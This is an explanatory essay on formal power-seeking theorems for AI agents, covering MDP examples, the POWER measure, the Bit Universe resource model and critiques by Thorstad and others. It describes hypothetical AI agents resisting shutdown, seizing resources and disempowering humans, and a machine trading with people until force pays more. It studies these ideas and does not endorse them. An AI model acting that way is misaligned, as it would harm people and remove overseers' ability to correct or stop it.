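# Formal power-seeking results in environments with no adversaries

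## A single agent in a world with no opponent

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what an ideally competent agent would do when an onlooker knows little about its goals. The best known come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. They proved that in many simple model worlds, most goals favour keeping options open and give a far-sighted agent reason to avoid being switched off. The conclusion resembles an older, less formal worry that a very capable AI would gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its designers had asked of it. The theorems concern a single agent, not necessarily a machine, that moves through a world and collects reward with no opponents.

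That last feature may seem odd to someone who comes to the subject from politics, because the standard explanation of why states pursue power is that other states exist. Structural realists, who explain what states do by the arrangement of the international system, start from the absence of any government above them. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that without such a government, a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy, so it has to look after itself. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, calls great-power competition endemic to the modern state system. A summary in India's World under the same title quotes his reason, that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that insecurity almost invariably drives great powers to compete for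 the means to security.

According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, Mearsheimer holds that even strong states seldom believe they have enough power while others have a significant amount. If one power outlasted all the others, that reason for seeking more would disappear. The introduction to *Tragizm polityki mocarstw*, the Polish edition of his main book, says that no great power is content with the status quo, with the possible exception of a state that has already become the hegemon, the only great power in the system. Waltz is more guarded. He held that his theory would no longer apply after a change *of* the system, as opposed to a change *within* it. The disappearance of every rival is presumably such a change, so his theory would make no prediction about whether the survivor would settle down.

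Other realists trace conflict to human nature rather than to the presence of rivals. Hans Morgenthau, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, attributed it to an *animus dominandi*, a timeless human desire to dominate. Hobbes before him wrote of "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceases only in death". Realists of this kind ranked the lack of a world government as a second-order cause, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. On their account, a state with no rivals left would still seek power. The encyclopedia entry objects that no observation or experiment could establish that everyone has such a drive.

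The theorems are based on the idea that power is useful for nearly any purpose, so they don't need to assume that the agent has rivals or wants power for its own sake. If that idea is right, an agent with no rivals left might still seek power as a means to some other goal. How far the mathematics supports this depends on how the model represents the agent, the world and the goal.

### A world of eight states

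Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a world of eight states. The agent begins at Start, where it can go left into one room, right into another, or straight to Off, which represents shutdown. It can never return to Start or cross from one room to the other. The left room has an entry, L0, with L1 and L2 behind it, and the right room has an entry, R0, with R1 and R2 behind it.

| The agent is at | It can go next to |
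|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0 or Off |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 again, or L2 |
| L2 | L1 only |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 again, or R2 |
| R2 | R2 again, or R1 |
| Off | Off only |

The rooms differ only in that the agent can stay at R2 as long as it likes but must leave L2 after a single step. An agent that cares only about L2 can therefore be there at most every second step, by moving back and forth between L2 and L1.

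This small world is an example of a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of one agent making a series of choices. An MDP has a finite set of *states* (here, the eight places), a set of *actions* (the available moves) and a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In the small world these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but the theorems also cover worlds with chance. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so an agent at R1 faces the same future however long it has been there.

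A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Turner and colleagues first define the world without a reward function, so they can keep the world fixed and study how behaviour changes with the goal. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, and an *optimal* policy collects the most reward possible.

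"Most" needs a convention about time. The usual one is a *discount rate*, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which each later step's reward is scaled down once more. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on scores

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose that L0 carries a reward of 1, R2 a reward of ½, and every other state 0. Going left collects the 1 once, after one step, for a score of γ. Going right to R2 and staying there collects ½ at every step from the second onward, for a score of γ²/(2(1 − γ)). Going left scores higher when γ is 0.5, by 0.5 to 0.25, but going right scores higher when γ is 0.9, by 4.05 to 0.9. The two scores are equal when γ is two-thirds, so an agent with the same goal goes left below that value and right above it.

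As γ approaches 1, the total usually grows without bound, so the natural quantity to compare is *average reward*, the reward per step over an endless run. Temporary rewards don't affect this average. In the example, going left averages 0, because it yields a single reward of 1 over an endless run, while going right averages ½. Several of the strongest theorems concern patient agents like this, for which all that matters is where they can end up.

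Two terms describe such end points. A *1-cycle* is a state in which the agent can choose to stay forever. L1, R1 and R2 are 1-cycles, but L2 is not. A *terminal state* is one the agent can never leave, because every action keeps it there. Off is the only terminal state in the small world, and it is also a 1-cycle. The agent can also alternate forever between the two states in either room. In the left room this can be the best option, since the agent has no other way to keep revisiting L2. In the right room it is never better than staying in the state with the higher reward, because alternating between R1 and R2 earns the average of their rewards.

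The reward function assigns Off a number, as it does every other state, and an agent that enters Off receives that number at every step from then on. If Off has the highest number on the map, a patient agent goes straight there. The model therefore has no built-in preference for staying on, so if most reward functions favour avoiding Off, the reason must be the layout of the map.

### What "no adversary" means

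In an MDP, "no adversary" means only that the transition function stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts, which is a weaker condition than it sounds.

Suppose a guard stands at the right-hand door of the small world and sends anyone who tries it to Off. R2 has a reward of 1, L1 has a reward of ½, every other state has a reward of 0, and the agent maximises average reward. Without the guard, the agent would go right and receive 1 per step. With the guard there, it goes left and receives ½ per step. The guard reduces the agent's reward, but he is not an adversary in the relevant sense because he only changes an entry in the transition function (the action "right" at Start now leads to Off). The agent plans around him as it would around a locked door.

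If the guard knows the agent's policy and can choose his door accordingly, he can block any policy that always goes the same way, and the agent earns nothing. The agent does best by randomising. If it goes right one time in three and left otherwise, and the guard has to pick a door before he sees which way it goes, the agent earns a third of a unit per step on average, whichever door he picks. In an MDP, randomising never earns the agent more, because every reward function has at least one optimal policy that fixes a single action for each state. This is why Turner and colleagues can define their optimal policies without it. When someone else chooses in response to the policy, the problem belongs to game theory, and theorems about MDPs no longer settle it.

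A transition function can also describe a guard who tosses a coin each morning to choose his door. It can even describe one who walks towards the agent whenever he sees it, provided that the state records his position and he always follows the same rule. Turner and colleagues treat the ghosts in the video game Pac-Man this way, purely as part of the game's dynamics. The ghosts hunt the player and can kill it, and they respond to its position, but they never work out the player's policy and revise their own.

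A model with no adversary can therefore still contain animals, markets, voters, and even people who dislike the agent and act on that dislike, as long as they follow a rule that the agent's policy does not alter. They are part of the environment, much as weather is. The model leaves out anyone who studies the agent and plans against it. That is a large omission for a human population facing a powerful agent, which raises the question of when it would be justified.

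### The singleton

One candidate is a world in which nobody is left who could mount an effective opposition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom includes among its powers the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach of Earth, but many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

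Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not specify what kind of thing the agency is. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing could thwart its plans. He also counts looser arrangements, such as many individuals and cultures that have come to share the same basic values, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, which gives everyone else a reason to join. He writes that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. In 2005 he thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

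The lone agent of an MDP corresponds only roughly to a singleton. Being alone in the model does not imply being powerful, so the mathematics fits an insect in a jar as well as it fits a world government. An MDP agent also has one reward function and one policy, while a singleton with internal disagreements may have neither. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts humanity as a singleton only if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent". A world parliament whose majority changed every few years might satisfy Bostrom's definition but fit this one poorly, and theorems about a fixed goal would not describe it well.

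The match is also loose because a singleton may still face adversaries. Bostrom's singleton is able to prevent threats, but this leaves open how much effort prevention takes. A dictatorship might stay supreme only because its secret police outguess a new set of conspirators each week. It has no equal, but its opponents study its habits, so it needs to be unpredictable. The MDP describes a singleton well only where the remaining inhabitants no longer adapt to what it does, or where their adapting makes no difference.

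Bostrom thought some singletons would have the traits people associate with large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, micro-management and a tendency to expand their own powers. But he warned against assuming that all of them would. The theorems offer a way to be more definite about whether a singleton would go on accumulating power, if their assumptions fit.

### Power over the world and power over others

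The realists and the MDP theorists also disagree about what power is. For Mearsheimer, states try to increase their share of total power, so one state's gain is another's loss. By that measure, a sole survivor already has all the power and has no more to seek.

Turner and colleagues instead adopt what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many projects, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most projects are closed to them. Their formal measure, POWER, scores a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there across many possible reward functions. The definition involves no second party, so an agent at R1 has more POWER than an agent at Off without anyone else having lost anything. It also follows that a singleton that had outlasted every rival could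 still increase what it is able to do.

The two kinds of power can overlap. Turner and colleagues recall AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that is set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and converts the Earth and everyone on it into computing equipment. Ruling people is not among the machine's goals, but they are made of matter it can use or are in its way.

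*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* does not settle whether seeking power over the environment generally leads an agent to take power from others. It conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents present, but it presents this as an extrapolation from its results and acknowledges that if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others is not yet formally understood. In the earlier work it cites on this point, which used games with a human player, the agent's goal had to refer to the human explicitly. An agent set to minimise a measure of the human's influence behaved like an enemy, and agents set to maximise it were helpful. A reward function over the eight states of the small world contains no such term, because that world has no other agent.

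## 2008 to 2016: from an informal argument to a model of resource gathering

The claim that power helps with nearly any purpose entered this literature as an informal argument about machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. As he pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so by its own standard it should resist being unplugged. It should also gather space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these helps with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

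Some of Omohundro's reasoning involves rivals. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he says one reason to acquire resources quickly is to prevent others from using them. But the chess robot would have a use for more computing power even if nobody competed with it for resources, as long as it had an opponent to play.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental value is something an agent values for what it leads to, while a final goal is something it values for its own sake. The thesis holds that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those values. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological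 urge. He noted that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves a great many human goals.

Bostrom saw no reason to assume that an agent with no competitors would stop gathering resources once it had enough computing power to run its own mind. Mature technology could turn basic resources into almost anything, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. Acquiring more would also take very little effort, because the agent could build and launch a single probe that would copy itself and spread through uninhabited space. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to protect the planet and work out better ways of running it.

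He applied the same reasoning to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would keep checking as long as doing so had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do.

This argument depends on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom accepted that agents without the necessary technology might not find expansion worthwhile, and that a singleton might avoid a technology that threatened its own stability. He also thought that other powerful agents would complicate the prediction in ways nobody yet fully understood, whereas the structural realists expected power-seeking because of rivals.

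### Would help, and will pursue

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins with the word "implying". *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.

An agent can recognise that something is useful and still turn it down because of what it would have to sacrifice. Thorstad's example is that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity, because it doesn't specify how much power agents would pursue.

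A formal model can close the gap between the two claims by assuming that the agent has one utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) and always maximises it. The agent then takes a resource if doing so leads to a higher score after all the downsides are counted. The modeller still has to show when taking a resource leads to a higher score.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built the first such model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and they credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI announced the paper in November 2015, before it was presented at a workshop of the AAAI conference the following year. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's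 argument obvious.

The model universe has n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action aᵢ there. A transition function Tᵢ then gives the region's next state:

next sᵢ = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

Chance plays no part in this, and a region's next state doesn't depend on what happens in any other region.

The regions are connected only through resources. The agent has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions or hold in reserve. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up the resources, return them, or produce new ones. At the next step, the pool is the reserve plus whatever comes back from the regions. One action, HALT, requires no resources.

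Resources in this model can include technologies that make certain actions possible, as well as fuel and raw materials. To represent space travel, the model can prevent the agent from affecting distant regions until it has obtained and spent the resources for the journey.

The run ends when the agent halts in every region. Its utility is then the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states:

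U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

In this model, utility depends only on the final state, whereas an MDP agent collects reward at every step. The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Its actions in such a region can be useful only by increasing utility in other regions. A strategy specifies all the agent's actions and allocations from start to finish, and the agent chooses one that leads to the highest final utility.

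### The theorem about cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources put into it and at least one action yields something new. A cheap lunch that needs no starting resources is a *free lunch*. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is narrower, since it requires every step to return at least what went in, and a half-built panel has returned nothing yet.

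An agent can't lower its score by taking a cheap lunch from a region it is indifferent to, provided that the plan draws only on resources it isn't using elsewhere, because it can leave the proceeds in reserve. So if an optimal strategy leaves room for a cheap lunch in such a region, at least one optimal strategy extracts resources there. But another optimal strategy might extract nothing.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the agent has to extract something. Let u be the highest score it can reach in all the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose that

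- some plan for the other regions scores more than u but needs extra resources;
- a cheap lunch in region i supplies those resources in time;
- the cheap lunch runs only on resources that the plan leaves free.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal strategy includes at least one action that produces new resources there.

The proof compares a strategy that combines the plan with the cheap lunch to one that takes nothing from region i. The agent can combine the two because they don't compete for resources, and it then scores more than u in the other regions, plus a constant for region i. If it takes nothing from region i, it has to manage the other regions without those resources, so it scores at most u, plus the same constant. Taking nothing from region i is therefore never optimal.

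The result extends to an agent that does care about region i. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of that region. If the plan for the other regions scores more than u + Δ, every optimal strategy still extracts something from region i, because the gain elsewhere exceeds any loss the agent could suffer in region i.

These conclusions are weaker than the paper's claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". The theorem guarantees only one resource-producing action, which might be small and harmless. The evidence that agents would take everything comes from an example.

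### The Bit Universe

In the paper's example, every region contains m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. The agent can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region, where every weight is zero or more.

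Burning a bit needs no energy, so it is a free lunch. Suppose the agent gives region h zero weight and the other regions positive weight, and at least m bits outside h start as 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in h, or all but one.

To see why, suppose a strategy ends with two bits in h still unburned. If any bit elsewhere is still 0, the agent could do better by burning one of the two and using the energy to change that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because there were at least m zeros to change and h supplied at most m − 2 units of energy. The agent could have kept that bit by burning one of the two in h instead, then burned the other, if necessary, to change the kept bit into a 1. In both cases a better strategy exists, so the original wasn't optimal.

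A case with two regions of three bits each, g and h, shows what happens as the agent gives more weight to h. Region g starts as 000 with a weight of 1, region h starts as 101 with a weight of w, and the agent starts with no energy. Using g alone, the agent can burn one bit and change another to 1, so u is 1. If w is zero, it does best by burning everything in h and setting all of g to 1, for a score of 3. The best results for other weights follow.

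| Weight of h | Final state of g | Final state of h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 11X | 1X1 | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1XX | 111 | 1 + 3w |

The extended theorem covers only part of this range. Here Δ is 3w, so the theorem guarantees extraction from h when 3 is greater than 1 + 3w, or when w is below two-thirds. But the agent burns something in h at any weight below 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for extraction but not necessary.

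Which bit the agent burns can also depend on which other bits are available. In one of the paper's examples, a low-weight region contains a 1 and a high-weight region contains a 0. With only these two bits, the agent burns the 1 to set the other bit. If a third region of medium weight contains a 0, the agent burns that 0 instead of the 1, even though it cares less about the region with the 1.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine that humans live in region h and have preferences about its state. If the inhabitants wanted h to stay at 101, they would be disappointed in every row of the table. At low weights the agent uses their region as fuel, and at high weights it rearranges the region to match its own preferences. The paper concludes that the agent doesn't leave h alone, whatever the agent's values are.

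That is true of the Bit Universe, where the agent's values can only be weights on the number of 1s. The general model also allows a utility function that gives 101 a value of more than 2 and every other state of h a value of 0. An agent with that utility function does best to work within g and leave h as it is. An agent therefore leaves a region alone if it values the region's current state enough, or if it can't gain enough from the region to justify the resources it would use.

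The result doesn't require an opponent, because the proof compares two strategies available to the same agent. The inhabitants of h lose their region because its contents are useful elsewhere, even if they don't resist the agent or want anything it wants.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the abundance of resources elsewhere in the universe would not do much to protect humanity. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent which can collect energy in the asteroid belt can also collect it on Earth, and will do both unless taking Earth's resources would require giving up more than they are worth. They cite estimates of roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day, and 10⁸ joules of chemical energy stored in the living matter on an average square metre.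 By those figures, stripping the biosphere would yield a one-off gain equal to about ten days of sunlight, so collecting sunlight would yield more energy over time.

Tipler's suggestion would hold for an agent that had run out of uses for energy. For example, if every bit outside h is already 1, the main theorem doesn't apply, because no plan can improve on u. Bostrom's paperclip-counting agent is meant to show that goals that leave an agent with no further use for energy are rarer than they look.

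### Trade and force

Other writers had argued that cooperation is a convergent instrumental goal. Mark Waser claimed that intelligent systems would have to become ethical for this reason, and J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically to benefit from trade. In the model, the agent can trade with a region's inhabitants or seize what they own. An agent indifferent to the region chooses whichever contributes more to its goals elsewhere.

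Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the machine will often trade with humans, as long as it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it could gain far more by rearranging the region in a way humans couldn't prevent, it would do that instead. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that aims to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate as long as that produced more digits, then stop as soon as destroying humanity would produce more.

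This prediction comes from the assumption that the agent maximises and a judgement that a very powerful agent would gain more by force than by trade. The main theorem doesn't establish it, because a trade that brings in something the agent didn't have also counts as a resource-producing action. An agent that only ever traded with region h could therefore satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

### Where the assumptions matter

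The division into regions simplifies the mathematics, but it also limits how people can resist the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that it isn't entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in boundaries. In their model, the agent can strip one region without polluting the next. The people who live there can fight back only within their own region, and only against what the agent has committed there. They can't touch the agent's reserve, which always carries over in full. This is a stronger assumption than the absence of an adversary in an MDP, where people may fight back as long as they follow a fixed rule.

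The paper also describes resources as "never detrimental", because they can only add to the agent's freedom of action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a careful version of this claim. If the environment and the objective stay fixed, and every existing option keeps its value and remains available without extra effort or resources, then adding options can't lower the best result the agent could achieve. But in practice, acquiring resources may take time, change the environment or provoke a response, and the calculation has to include those effects. The theorem avoids most of them by considering only cheap lunches.

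The result is also easier to get in the Bit Universe because resources there are useful everywhere. A unit of energy from h works just as well in g, and moving it uses no resources. The general theorem doesn't assume this, but it does require that region i can supply what the plan for the other regions needs. Bostrom's point about mature technology is a reason to expect that this requirement would often hold for a very advanced agent, but a weaker reason to expect it for an agent with today's transport and manufacturing.

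The model also has no penalty for making plans or for their length or complexity. Only the final state counts, so a plan with a million steps is no worse than one with ten that reaches the same state. The proof for the Bit Universe relies on this when it adds further steps to a finished strategy. If each change from 0 to 1 instead reduced utility by more than 1, the agent in the two-region case with w equal to zero would do best to do nothing.

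The agent also has to know every transition function in advance, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe it as more or less omniscient. They argue that a system that only approximates maximisation would still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. But they acknowledge that their model can't show when a limited agent would begin to behave this way.

The theorems support Omohundro's argument about gathering resources, but they give less support to his other drives and add little to his argument about self-preservation. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in any region can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all its effective actions once certain regions enter certain states. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls such rules somewhat ad hoc.

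Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers these assumptions too specific to support the general thesis. Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of situations, so a result that depends on discrete regions and particular rules for producing resources can give it only limited support.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects mainly to what the theorems leave unproved. (His restatement adds up utility over every time step and lets the agent burn only 1s. Neither detail matches the original, but his objections don't depend on them.) He finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent indifferent to humanity would treat it badly, and compares this to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. But the argument that AI will seek power is supposed to cover many kinds of agents, including those that care about people.

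For agents that do care, Thorstad thinks the model shows only that they will make trade-offs. He would find it neither surprising nor threatening if a powerful agent sometimes moved resources out of the region where humans live. A trade-off that permanently disempowered humanity would be alarming, but he sees no argument that such trade-offs are likely. He is right about the theorems, which guarantee only a single resource-producing action. In the Bit Universe, the agent does strip away nearly all the resources, but the goals there are simple and the plans take no resources to carry out, so it is weak evidence about other worlds.

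Thorstad also lists remedies that philosophers have developed to block objectionable trade-offs, including moral constraints on maximisation, aversion to risk and limits on how large utilities can be. Aversion to risk would change nothing in this model, because nothing in it is random. The model's utilities are already limited, because it has finitely many states, and a tighter limit would help only if it kept the possible gains elsewhere below the loss in the human region. A constraint that ruled out certain actions would work, because the agent could then maximise only over the remaining actions.

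Benson-Tilsen and Soares wouldn't object to that in principle. They conclude that designers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them goals with the right incentives towards the regions where humans live. They and Thorstad differ over how hard this would be. Thorstad suggests, for instance, that an agent could estimate the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and ignore any act for which that probability was too low. This would protect people only as far as the estimates were accurate for the acts the agent considered, including ones no human had thought of. Thorstad grants that there is more to say on both sides, but points out that the theorems would contribute nothing to that discussion.

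He makes a similar point about the weight on region h. Human designers presumably choose this weight and could easily make it large, and the agent would then move resources into the human region. The two-region case suggests that a large weight isn't enough, because the agent brings in energy from g but spends it on turning 101 into 111. The designers would also have to specify what counts as a good state of the region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated for this to happen by default. Thorstad notes that they assert this without arguing for it in any detail.

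Thorstad also objects that the argument needs a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to appreciate the reasons against doing so. This objection applies to the Bit Universe, where the agent only counts 1s. But the general model lets the utility for each region be arbitrarily complicated, and an agent could understand every moral reason perfectly without being moved by any of them. Bostrom defended that possibility in the same 2012 paper, arguing that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Thorstad answers that the possibility isn't enough, and that someone has to show advanced agents would in fact be unmoved by such reasons.

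The objection about the variety of possible goals is the one that can't be answered within the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to acquire resources when doing so yields more than it uses up. But their theorems only show what follows if a given utility function meets certain conditions. They include no way of measuring how many utility functions meet those conditions, so the mathematics doesn't establish the claim about "most" agents.

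## 2019 to 2021: measuring power by the options a state leaves open

To turn "most agents" into a mathematical claim, a model has to treat the agent's goal as unknown and measure how much power each state gives the agent. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the paper that became *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offered a way to do both. Its model is an MDP whose reward function the onlooker doesn't know, with no regions or special category of resources. The states' rewards are assumed to be independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. The onlooker can then ask what share of reward functions make a given path optimal.

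### The first version and its correction

One theorem in the 2019 version was supposed to connect the power of a state with what optimal agents do. The power of a state is a sum of contributions from the paths that lead out of it. Each path contributes the probability that it is optimal, multiplied by the average score it earns when it is. Suppose that one group of paths contributes 2K times as much power as another. By the theorem, the group that contributes more is at least K times as likely to contain the optimal path. (The 2 is there because, with rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a path that turns out to be optimal earns between ½ and 1 per step on average.)

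But each contribution already has the probability as a factor. To work out how much power a group of paths contributes, one must first know how likely the group is to be optimal, which is what the theorem was meant to predict. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out this problem with the interpretation. Before the end of December 2019, Turner posted a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, in which he called the relationship "a bit tautological". He knew of no mistake in the proofs, but he had read too much into one of them.

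The correction includes an example that Shah suggested. Someone can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school and enter a third. A trade school graduate can also go on to college. Suppose only the careers carry reward, and each is equally likely to be the best. Trade school leaves three careers open and college leaves two. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three careers averages ¾ and the best of two averages ⅔, so for a patient agent trade school is the more powerful state. But for two-thirds of goals the best plan is to go straight to college, because a detour through trade school only delays the career.

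The example also shows how weak the theorem's guarantee could be. From the starting point, each career contributes ⅓ × ¾, or ¼, so the college route contributes ½ and the trade school route ¼. That ratio of 2 makes K equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees only that college is at least as likely as trade school to be optimal, when it is actually twice as likely.

Turner concluded that it's impossible to prove that agents seek whichever future states have the most power. Some powerful states are too far out of the way, and the best action depends on where the agent starts. An appendix to the final paper gives a counterexample with the same numbers, in which an action that leads to a power of ¾ is optimal for a third of reward functions and an action that leads to ⅔ is optimal for the other two-thirds. I think this strengthens the theory, if anything, because a theory that defined power as whatever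 agents seek would predict nothing.

When Turner and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, it had a new title, an additional author (Andrew Critch) and a different set of theorems. The transition function could now involve chance. The 2019 results had related power to behaviour only for agents that were extremely patient or extremely impatient, while some of the new ones held at every discount rate. The biggest change was that the theorems no longer needed the IID assumption. The team had written in 2019 that they "could not prove much of interest" without it. The main claim also became conditional: if the environment has certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power.

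### Visit distributions

The theorems compare what an agent can do from different states, so they need a way to describe a course of action that doesn't mention the goal. A *visit distribution* does this. It records how much time the agent spends in each state under a given policy, with later steps scaled down by the discount rate. For a policy that starts in state s, the weight on state x is

f(x) = P(agent is in x at step 0) + γ P(agent is in x at step 1) + γ² P(agent is in x at step 2) + …

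The weights always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The policy's score under a reward function is each state's weight times its reward, summed over all states.

In the world of eight states, an agent at R1 with a γ of 0.5 has these possibilities:

| Policy from R1 | Weight on R1 | Weight on R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at R1 | 2 | 0 |
| Move to R2 and stay there | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate between R1 and R2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

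An agent at L1 has only two possibilities, staying and alternating, because it can't remain at L2.

A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if, for at least one reward function and discount rate, it scores strictly higher than every alternative from the same state. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated because its weights are a blend of the other two rows, one-third "stay" and two-thirds "move", so its score always lies between theirs. At L1 both possibilities are non-dominated, because staying is best for an agent that prefers L1 and alternating is best for one that prefers L2.

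### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues write their measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s, the highest score that any policy starting there can reach under a given reward function. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent's choices can't affect it. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions.

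The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. After the subtraction, the first remaining reward arrives one step later, so the remaining discounts are γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor divides by that sum. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and it converges to a finite value as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues suggest another way to think about the average, using an agent that can travel between any two states. The agent occasionally receives a random task and has as much free time as it likes between tasks. It does best to go to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there for the next task.

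For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the values in the small world take only a few lines to work out.

At Off, the agent collects the same reward forever, so the weighted average of its future rewards is R(Off), which has mean ½.

At R1, the agent can stay and earn an average reward of R(R1), or move to R2 and stay there for an average reward of R(R2). It picks the higher one, and the higher of two uniform draws is ⅔ on average, so R1 has a POWER of ⅔ at every discount rate.

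At L1, staying gives R(L1). Alternating gives L2 on the next step, L1 on the one after, and so on, for a weighted average of

(R(L2) + γR(L1)) / (1 + γ)

The agent alternates if L2 has the higher reward and stays otherwise. In both cases it gets the higher of the two rewards on odd-numbered steps and R(L1) on even-numbered ones. The higher reward averages ⅔ and R(L1) averages ½, so the POWER of L1 is

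(⅔ + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

| State | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| L1 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that barely cares about the future would have nearly as much POWER at L1 as at R1, since each state offers two next steps. A patient agent has less POWER at L1 than at R1, because it can visit L2 but can't stay there.

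L2 is worse than L1 at a γ of 0.5 because the agent has to spend a step returning to L1 before it has any choice. In general, a corridor of k forced steps reduces the POWER of what lies at the end of it:

POWER at the entrance = (1 − γᵏ) × ½ + γᵏ × POWER at the end

The ½ is the average reward of a state that the agent didn't choose. A delay can therefore reverse which of two states has more POWER. In an example from the 2019 version, one state leads to three terminal states after a forced step, and another leads directly to two. The first state has more POWER only when γ is above ⅔.

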